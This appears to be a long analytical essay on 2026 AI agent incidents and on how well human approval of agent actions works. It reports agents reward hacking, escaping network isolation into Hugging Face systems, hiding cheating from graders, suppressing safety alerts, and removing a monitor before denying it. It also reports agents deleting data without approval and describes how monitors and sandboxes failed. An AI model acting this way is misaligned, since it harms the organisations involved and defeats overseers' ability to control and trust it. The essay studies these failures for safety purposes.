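Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, which resemble those at Knight Capital. Knight's staff ignored their 97 emails, but OpenAI's staff read the alert of 27 June, found the right cause and let the test run. The alert may have looked like a sign that the test was going as planned, since the test involved attacking software. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise how much information the agents were sharing with one another.

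OpenAI's repair also failed for a reason that Knight's couldn't have, because the agents looked for a way around it. They lost one route on 5 and 6 July and were using another by 8 July.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The agents took about 17,600 actions in total, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face's own team detected and stopped the activity on its systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure, but found no effect on its customers' data.

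Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with its own breach.

This is the best documented of the three cases. Hugging Face published its own analysis, OpenAI published 37 pages, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91. However, OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI and the advisers it hired for information about the missed warnings in May and June and about how the models behaved in training.

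### What the agents were after

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, the same term it used for the boat that circled for points in 2016.

The most informative numbers concern which tasks led to trouble. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them, at least some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The ratio between the two groups is

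$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them work longer. This fits agents that turn to forbidden methods when permitted ones fail. It doesn't fit an agent that was mainly interested in breaking out, which would have had no reason to prefer the hard tasks.

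Training had rewarded these methods. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a post a particular time stamp, which its tools couldn't do. It took more control of its environment than it had been given, changed the time and was also rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run, it found that such out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent as training went on. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the program that graded them, although OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

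OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. A monitor that reads the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and OpenAI has since extended that monitor to research. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after the event, when it knew what to look for. A warning also doesn't guarantee that staff will intervene. On 27 June, staff had a warning and decided to carry on.

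### Further disclosures in 2026

Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* contrasts incidents in which models broke through their isolation with those caused by configuration errors. In the latter, the errors had left a way out and the models had been told they were in a simulation, so an agent could do real damage without disregarding anything it had been told.

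On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which draws on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company has since built a tool that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But under the targets OpenAI set in August, an agent could keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. A warning should reach staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 to establish that it is a false alarm or else pause the work.

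In October OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened the systems that monitor them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). A researcher had told one agent not to post messages in the workplace chat, and on 3 October it suppressed safety alerts too. On 6 October another agent removed a monitor while copying code, despite instructions never to disable it, and then denied it. Nothing automatically stopped either run.

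The October cases are less dramatic than the July breach but in some ways more worrying. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* points out that the models were already available to the public and were doing ordinary programming. A test that invited attacks therefore cannot explain their behaviour. OpenAI already required its automatic reviewer for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get round security measures. OpenAI has now given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring, which makes the company's August estimate of what the reviewer would have caught look optimistic.

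In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI says it paused internal access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. According to Cross's *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, among other things.

### The UN panel's two readings

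In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face breach. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), lists three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

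Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends largely on the word "reliably" in the definition. Yue stopped her agent only because she reached the computer in time, and OpenAI shut down its tests soon after it understood what was happening. Yue was unable to constrain her agent for minutes, and OpenAI was unable to constrain its agents for days. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. The panel is more cautious and neither predicts a severe loss of control nor estimates its probability, but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

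The panel offers two explanations for the breach. Its default explanation is that OpenAI overlooked basic security and that safeguards are falling behind what the models can do. The second, which it considers more serious, is that current training can give agents goals of their own and lead them to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The record supports both readings, because they explain different things. Neglected security explains why the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they kept trying. The training records help explain that, though they have nothing to do with the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The two readings differ mainly in what they imply for the future. Better sandboxes should be enough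 if poor security is the whole problem, but if training keeps producing agents that look for ways around restrictions, sandboxes will have to withstand increasingly capable attempts from the inside.

"Goals of their own" also covers two different possibilities. An agent may have learned to get a high score by any means that works, a goal its training rewarded by mistake. Or it may have learned to avoid oversight even when oversight doesn't hinder it. The 93% figure supports the first possibility for the July agents. The October cases are more relevant to the second, about which the figure provides little evidence.

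### Evidence that could separate them

OpenAI says it can't yet explain the October cases. It plans to use paired tests, repeated runs from the same point and measurements of the models' internal activity to find out whether the agents misunderstood why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it.

A paired test changes one detail and keeps the rest of the job the same. Suppose agents copy 1,000 programs to match a piece of reference code. Half the programs contain a safety monitor that the reference lacks, and half contain an equally dispensable logging tool. If the agents drop the monitor 40 times and the logging tool 38 times, they are probably copying carelessly. If they drop the logging tool only 5 times, something about monitoring makes them more likely to remove it. OpenAI could easily run this comparison. Rerunning an agent several times from just before it removed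 the monitor would show whether it nearly always does so at that point or did so once by chance.

Another useful test would be to explain the purpose of monitoring in the instructions. A clear explanation should largely resolve a misunderstanding, but a tendency to evade monitoring should persist, perhaps with new justifications. The existing evidence leans slightly against simple ignorance. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them".

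For the July breach, the most useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding successful cheating in one and penalising it in the other, then compare them on new tasks that can't be solved honestly. A large difference would show that the rewards produced the behaviour. OpenAI's records show that probing increased during training, which is some evidence that the rewards caused it, but other things also change during training, including the model's ability to probe.

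Researchers should also count attempts separately from successes. Better security should reduce the number of agents that get out whichever reading is correct, so a fall in successful breaches wouldn't show which one is. If attempts per thousand runs remain high after security improves, training is still producing the behaviour. The incident of 20 September can't establish a rate, but it shows that a model was still getting around its isolation after OpenAI had begun to rebuild it.

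Some of this evidence may soon come from outside OpenAI. In November the company named four groups that will have access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which may let it check the kind of training data that its July analysis left out.

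### The limits of incident evidence

These cases don't show how often agents fail. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that a ledger by the security company Manifold lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 at that company alone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands. The totals differ so much partly because there is no agreed definition of an incident, and none of them comes with the number of runs that had no incident. If the 59 incidents came from a million runs, the rate would be about one in 17,000, but if they came from a billion, it would be about one in 17 million.

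The public cases are also a selected group. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six reports that OpenAI chose to release in September under a new disclosure framework. Lemkin and Yue were well known in the industry, so their complaints spread quickly. If the piano tuners lost 200 emails in the same way, hardly anyone would hear about it. Failures that nobody notices don't appear in any list, so agents that conceal their mistakes will be underrepresented.

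Even the published accounts omit much of the information needed to find a cause. In Manifold's ledger, the root cause was fully disclosed for only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version for only 12%. Where the root cause wasn't fully disclosed, outsiders can't tell how much was due to the model, the harness or the agent's permissions. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

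Several of the worst cases happened in tests with reduced safeguards, so they probably overstate what the same models would do for customers. OpenAI's agents had been told to attack software, with production safeguards off and sometimes with far more time to reason than the company's products allow. The tests still show what the models can do. But Replit and OpenClaw were in everyday use, and users can also reduce safeguards, for example by switching off permission checks.

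There is also no comparison with humans. People delete live databases by mistake and attack systems they have no right to enter, so judging the agents fairly would require knowing how often people do these things in the same jobs.

Finally, the cases are weak evidence about how well human approval works, because neither Lemkin nor Yue saw a request to approve. Both had asked their agents to wait for approval, but the agents deleted data anyway. Asking an agent to wait is different from having a control that makes it wait. Even with such a control, Yue might have approved a list of 200 proposed deletions without reading them all.

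## Does a person in the loop make an agent safer?

An approval step prevents harm only when the person refuses a bad action. Engineers studied how well people catch a machine's mistakes long before language models existed, because factories and aircraft already relied on people to supervise machines that did most of the work. They found that people did this poorly, and early evidence suggests the same is true when people approve an agent's actions one step at a time. People seem to pay more attention when they judge a whole plan.

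### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens, and an operator who hardly ever runs the plant by hand loses the skill needed to take over. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, because the operator gets less practice and the failures that reach her are the difficult ones.

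After a year with a good mail assistant, for example, the owner of the piano-tuning firm may no longer remember which tuner is good with old instruments, so she may not notice a bad booking.

Later researchers used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a related bias, anchoring, people are more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. A permission prompt encourages both because it always starts with the agent's proposed action.

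*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get her own task done and also check the agent as it works on it. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes.

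Their direct evidence about agents comes mainly from programmers. In interviews, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They felt distant from code they had to review. Others have written that approving an agent's steps is mind-numbing. This is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but showing that their skills have declined would require testing the same people before and after months of supervising agents.

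Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the decline comes from other technology. Bainbridge wrote about operators of industrial plants, and the research on complacency and loss of awareness also predates language-model agents. Some newer studies concern chatbots, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It is reasonable to expect a similar decline with agents, since the same kinds of attention and knowledge are involved. But a programmer who supervises an agent may still write some of her own code, and nobody yet knows how much practice is enough to prevent the decline.

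One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action partway through a plan she has to keep in mind. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Anthropic's experienced users have shifted from approving actions to interrupting the agent, which gives the objection some support but doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

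Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user less careful. This would be a form of reward hacking in which human approval is the faulty score. They infer this risk from how developers train models and do not cite a measured case.

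### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic published the largest direct test of step-by-step approval in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

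Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring consent from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The commands that fooled the classifier were apparently hard for people too, so testers were less likely to catch the commands for which the firm would most need them.

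Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which describes "approval fatigue", where people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

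### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. In the same announcement, it says that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and it recommends the feature for running its newest models for hours at a time. Anthropic also built the classifier, and its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the selection happened to suit the classifier.

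The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs. A programmer who knows that a directory holds the only copy of an experiment has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to refuse to delete it. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The first effect seems likely to be larger, so 13.6% probably understates how well people protect their own work. Even so, to match the classifier, they would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

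The experiment doesn't measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands and been useless. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, says about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. That suggests the classifier doesn't block constantly, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Outside reaction was fairly sympathetic. Willison wrote that he "absolutely" accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also described an attack that a classifier might not detect. A stranger's code package contains instructions for the agent to download files before running the tests, and the download command steals the user's data. A person would also have trouble detecting this, because the command in the approval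 prompt looks routine.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. There was a gap at every level of severity.

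Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real code and real consequences. But the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work, as Anthropic recommends.

Differences in flagging could also produce the gap. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3%. If monitoring is more sensitive in auto mode and flags 2,625 sessions, again including all 63, the share is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally harmful. The rate of serious harm across all sessions in each mode would show whether the modes differ, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

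### Evidence from outside Anthropic

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment by Yan that suggests something similar. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. But people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

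Surveys suggest that even careful users approve some agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven kinds of action. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

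Reading the code an agent produces doesn't make up for carelessly approving its actions, because the agent can delete a file or send a password elsewhere without leaving a trace in that code. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands. Having something concrete to look at may help, though careful people may simply check both the diffs and the actions.

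Developers who knew of problems with agents reported less careful review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

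All these figures are self-reported. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid research platform, and discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, many because they were answered suspiciously fast. The survey can't show what share of all developers behave this way, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, it might ask permission to run a Python file called "setup.py" without showing what the code would do, so even an alert user couldn't give informed approval. But 80 of the 105 reports involved users who had allowed all actions in advance, so most of these cases show people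 giving up on review rather than making mistakes while reviewing.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users approve actions without reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. If only one proposed action in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Testing whether users read the prompts requires knowing which proposals were bad, so the experiment with planted commands is more informative than millions of ordinary approval decisions.

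### What an unreliable reviewer is worth

The earlier calculation for the piano tuners' assistant assumed that the owner refuses every wrong deletion. Suppose instead that she refuses a fraction $c$ of them and still approves every right one. A correct deletion again saves her 0.5 minutes, a wrong one costs her 20, and a question costs 0.1. If $p$ is the probability that deletion is right, the expected gain from asking is now

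$$\text{ask: } 0.5p - 20(1-c)(1-p) - 0.1$$

Deleting without asking is still worth $20.5p - 20$, and leaving the message alone is worth nothing.

With the testers' rate of 13.6%, asking is better than deleting only when $p$ is below 0.963, and better than leaving the message alone only when $p$ is above 0.977. No probability satisfies both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. The assistant should delete messages with $p$ above 0.976 and leave the others alone.

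| Share of wrong deletions the owner refuses | Asking is the best choice when $p$ is |
|---|---|
| 100% | between 0.2 and 0.995 |
| 90% | between 0.84 and 0.994 |
| 50% | between 0.962 and 0.990 |
| 20.5% or less | never |

When the probability that deleting is right is 0.98, asking a perfect reviewer is worth 0.39 minutes. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, asking is worth 0.04 minutes, less than the 0.09 minutes for deleting without asking. She spends six seconds on each prompt, which is more time than she saves on average by stopping mistakes.

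The limit of 20.5% comes from the point where deleting and leaving are equally good, because that is where a second opinion helps most. If $B$ is the benefit of a right action, $C$ the cost of a wrong one and $q$ the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile for some probability only if

$$c > q\left(\frac{1}{B} + \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

For the mail assistant, this limit is $0.1 \times (2 + 0.05) = 0.205$. Making mistakes more harmful hardly changes it. Even if a wrong deletion wasted a thousand hours, the limit would still be about 20%, because the assistant would then delete only when nearly certain and leave the owner almost no mistakes to catch.

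The benefit of the action matters much more. If the assistant proposes to rearrange a tuner's day, which saves the owner ten minutes if it is right and wastes 20 if it is wrong, the limit falls to 1.5%. The assistant should then ask even an owner who catches only 13.6% of mistakes whenever its probability of being right is between about 0.64 and 0.96. Asking a poor reviewer can therefore be worthwhile when an action is valuable but doubtful, although prompts about trivial actions waste her attention.

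She could also read more carefully, but if she spends 15 seconds on each question about a deletion instead of six, she has to catch at least 51% of the mistakes to make asking worthwhile.

The 13.6% rate is only an illustration here, because it comes from people reviewing one dangerous command in somebody else's code. The owner may be much better at recognising a letter from a customer. She could measure her own rate by having someone slip a few wrong proposals among the real ones, a method that Mitchell and colleagues recommend and call "canaries". The assistant can also safely leave a message alone, whereas an agent halfway through moving a database may have no harmless option.

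### Plans get more attention than permissions

Users are more likely to object when they see the whole job than when they approve one action at a time. Claude Code can present a plan before it begins, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for individual permissions.

A plan is closer to what users know than a command is. The owner of the piano-tuning firm can tell that she doesn't want to cancel all of Friday's appointments, but she may have no opinion about a command that updates 14 rows in a table. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users also have fewer plans than commands to review. Forty prompts at six seconds each take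 four minutes, which is enough time to read one plan properly.

But some users reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different style, not because they have caught a mistake. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans would have done harm, or how many harmful plans users accepted. The 39% shows that users engage with plans. An experiment like the one with 1,053 testers, with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, would test whether users also notice problems in the plans.

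An agent may also depart from a plan after a person approves it. The developers in Mitchell and colleagues' review who trusted the plan as a guide to the agent's behaviour would not notice. An agent could ask for confirmation again partway through, and people may like that. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single one at the end. After interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues suggest that a user should be able to reject an approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that is refused one command can propose a slightly different one for the same purpose.

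A person who reads a plan carefully may still adopt the agent's judgement as her own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. The task included four decisions with two reasonable options each, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each decision, the analyst's agent was randomly assigned an option to favour. The agent argued for it honestly, and the analysts didn't know it had been given a preference.

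The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

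TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that both options were always defensible and that the researchers had set up the agents to persuade. An analyst who follows a sound argument hasn't given up her independence. This is fair, so the trial doesn't show experts approving errors. The effect on the final recommendation was also weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts did too, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. In the main analysis, the researchers couldn't rule out chance as the explanation for this difference.

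Still, a firm that has a person approve an agent's plan usually wants a second opinion. The trial suggests that the person will mostly agree with the agent where the evidence leaves room for choice. Experts may be less likely to go along with real mistakes, since these give them something definite to object to. Only 3 of the 50 analysts with an agent made a serious error of method, compared with 6 of the 11 without one. But those 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced, so the difference may have nothing to do with the agent.

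### Approved steps and an outcome nobody approved

Even a perfectly attentive person can approve a series of steps that ends badly. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people and agents work at different levels. The user thinks about the task, the permission system checks single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. In Huang's example, a record might list 47 approvals without showing what the approved steps led to.

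This could happen when the piano tuners plan a route. The assistant asks to copy Friday's customers from the address book into a spreadsheet, and the owner agrees. It then asks to save the spreadsheet in the firm's usual shared folder, and later to give a freelance tuner access to that folder so he can see his route. She agrees to both. The owner read all three requests and each was reasonable, but the freelancer can now read everything else in the folder, including other customers' addresses and unpaid bills.

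When harm comes from a combination of steps, a person or program that checks each step separately can miss it. Huang's own cases don't really demonstrate this, though the argument doesn't depend on them. In the Replit and OpenClaw deletions, the users saw no request to refuse. In a third case, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after a coding tool decided to delete and rebuild an environment. Huang says that nobody had authorised the tool to make that decision, so the problem was again a missing approval rather than a series of misleading ones.

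Huang wants users to specify the outcome they authorise, preferably in a form a computer can verify, and treats a request without such a specification as a licence rather than a task. This would suit some jobs. For example, a firm's owner could require that no one outside the firm can open a customer's record, and a program could test that after every step. Good treatment of a customer is much harder to specify, so for many jobs a person would still have to check the result.

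### A safety driver and a car without one

Road traffic allows a rare comparison between automation with a person in charge of safety and automation without one. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver at the wheel was on the loop, because the car was driving itself without requiring her approval.

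The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system drove. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms from stopping the car needlessly, and it relied on the driver to compensate for these limits. But the driver had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

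The Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, which the company could have expected from Bainbridge's work. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

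Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated the human rate from police and mileage records and adjusted it for the streets where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 99%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

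Critics point out that Waymo's own staff carry out these comparisons between its taxis and human drivers. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a taxi can beat it without being safer than a sober professional in a new car. Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

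There were also too few miles to compare deaths. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 / 10^8} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The study covered about a fifth of that distance, although Waymo's total has grown since.

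The two cases show that a person on board can fail to prevent a death, and that a system without one can build up a good record. They don't show that removing the driver made cars safer, because Waymo had better technology than Uber had in 2018 and used safety drivers for years before it did without them. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations, so people haven't left the system entirely. Finding out which arrangement is safer requires counting crashes, and several conditions make that possible in traffic.

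| Condition | Driverless taxis | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of exposure | Miles driven | Tool calls, tasks or hours, with no agreed choice |
| A defined harm that companies must report | Crashes, with grades of injury | No agreed definition of an incident, and mostly voluntary disclosure |
| A human rate for the same work | Police and mileage records | Almost none |
| A limited setting | Mapped areas of a few cities | Whatever the user asks for |
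| Enough exposure to see rare harm | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths in the 2025 study | Probably, but the records belong to the companies |

General-purpose agents clearly meet only the last condition, and outsiders can't make much use of it. Of the missing information, the human error rate may be the hardest to obtain. Police record serious crashes whoever is driving, but no public body counts how often office workers delete the wrong messages or send a file to the wrong person.

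Agents that change live software come closest to meeting the conditions. Many software firms already record the share of their changes that cause a failure, and could keep separate figures for changes by staff, by agents whose actions a person approved, and by agents that worked alone. They would have to assign similar jobs to the three groups at random. Otherwise the agents that worked alone would probably get the easiest jobs and look safer than they are.

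## What can replace step-by-step approval?

Every alternative to step-by-step approval still needs a person at some point. That person may set limits before the agent starts, answer its questions while it works, or read the records afterwards. The alternatives differ in how much attention they require and in which problems they miss when the person gives less.

### Limits set beforehand

The simplest alternative is to make the worst actions impossible. If the piano tuners' assistant uses a mail account that can't delete messages, it can't delete any, however it interprets its instructions. Prompt injection can't change the account's permissions either, because the mail server enforces them outside the model. Replit's customer, by contrast, had only told his agent to leave the code alone.

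A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole computer. The agent works on copies of files and can reach only approved network addresses. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any job that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. OpenAI's agents escaped through this kind of connection.

A spending cap limits losses without anyone having to estimate how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the assistant may refund up to $40 at a time and $200 a day. If it misreads the refund policy one morning and the owner notices that evening, the firm has lost at most $200. The cap has to block payments automatically, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit couldn't do. It also works only for harm that a program can count, so it can't limit rudeness to customers.

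Firms can also make actions reversible. The assistant could move messages to a folder instead of deleting them, and hold each reply for ten minutes before sending it. The delay helps only if someone checks the replies in that time.

All these limits require people to predict what the agent will need. If they allow too little, the agent keeps stopping, and they tend to loosen the rules, as many Claude Code users did when they let it run any Python program. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as in Willison's "lethal trifecta".

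### Anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people state in advance their reasons as well as the limits they set for the agent. The user writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, reviews what the agent did, and revises the agenda for the next run. The agenda states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to the user.

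Their example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. When it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals go mostly to them. To use invented figures, the agent might decline 9 of 15 requests from students and 3 of 45 from everyone else. The leader cares about teaching and would object to refusing 60% of students' requests, but she could have approved all 12 refusals one at a time without noticing the pattern. Once she sees it, she can add a rule that the agent must ask her before declining the same student twice.

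The theory behind this is that people control a system only if its behaviour would change if their reasons changed. An agent can respond well to a person's immediate reasons, such as a full calendar, but still ignore their longer-term commitment to teaching.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways the method can fail: the user writes a poor agenda, the software doesn't convert it into a form the agent can follow, the agent doesn't comply, or nobody reads the records properly. Baum and colleagues would ask the user to answer for a poor agenda or careless reading, and the provider to answer for the software and the agent's compliance. Even a blameless user owes an explanation if the harm falls within her role. This partly fills the responsibility gap that Chan and colleagues discuss, though it doesn't settle who pays.

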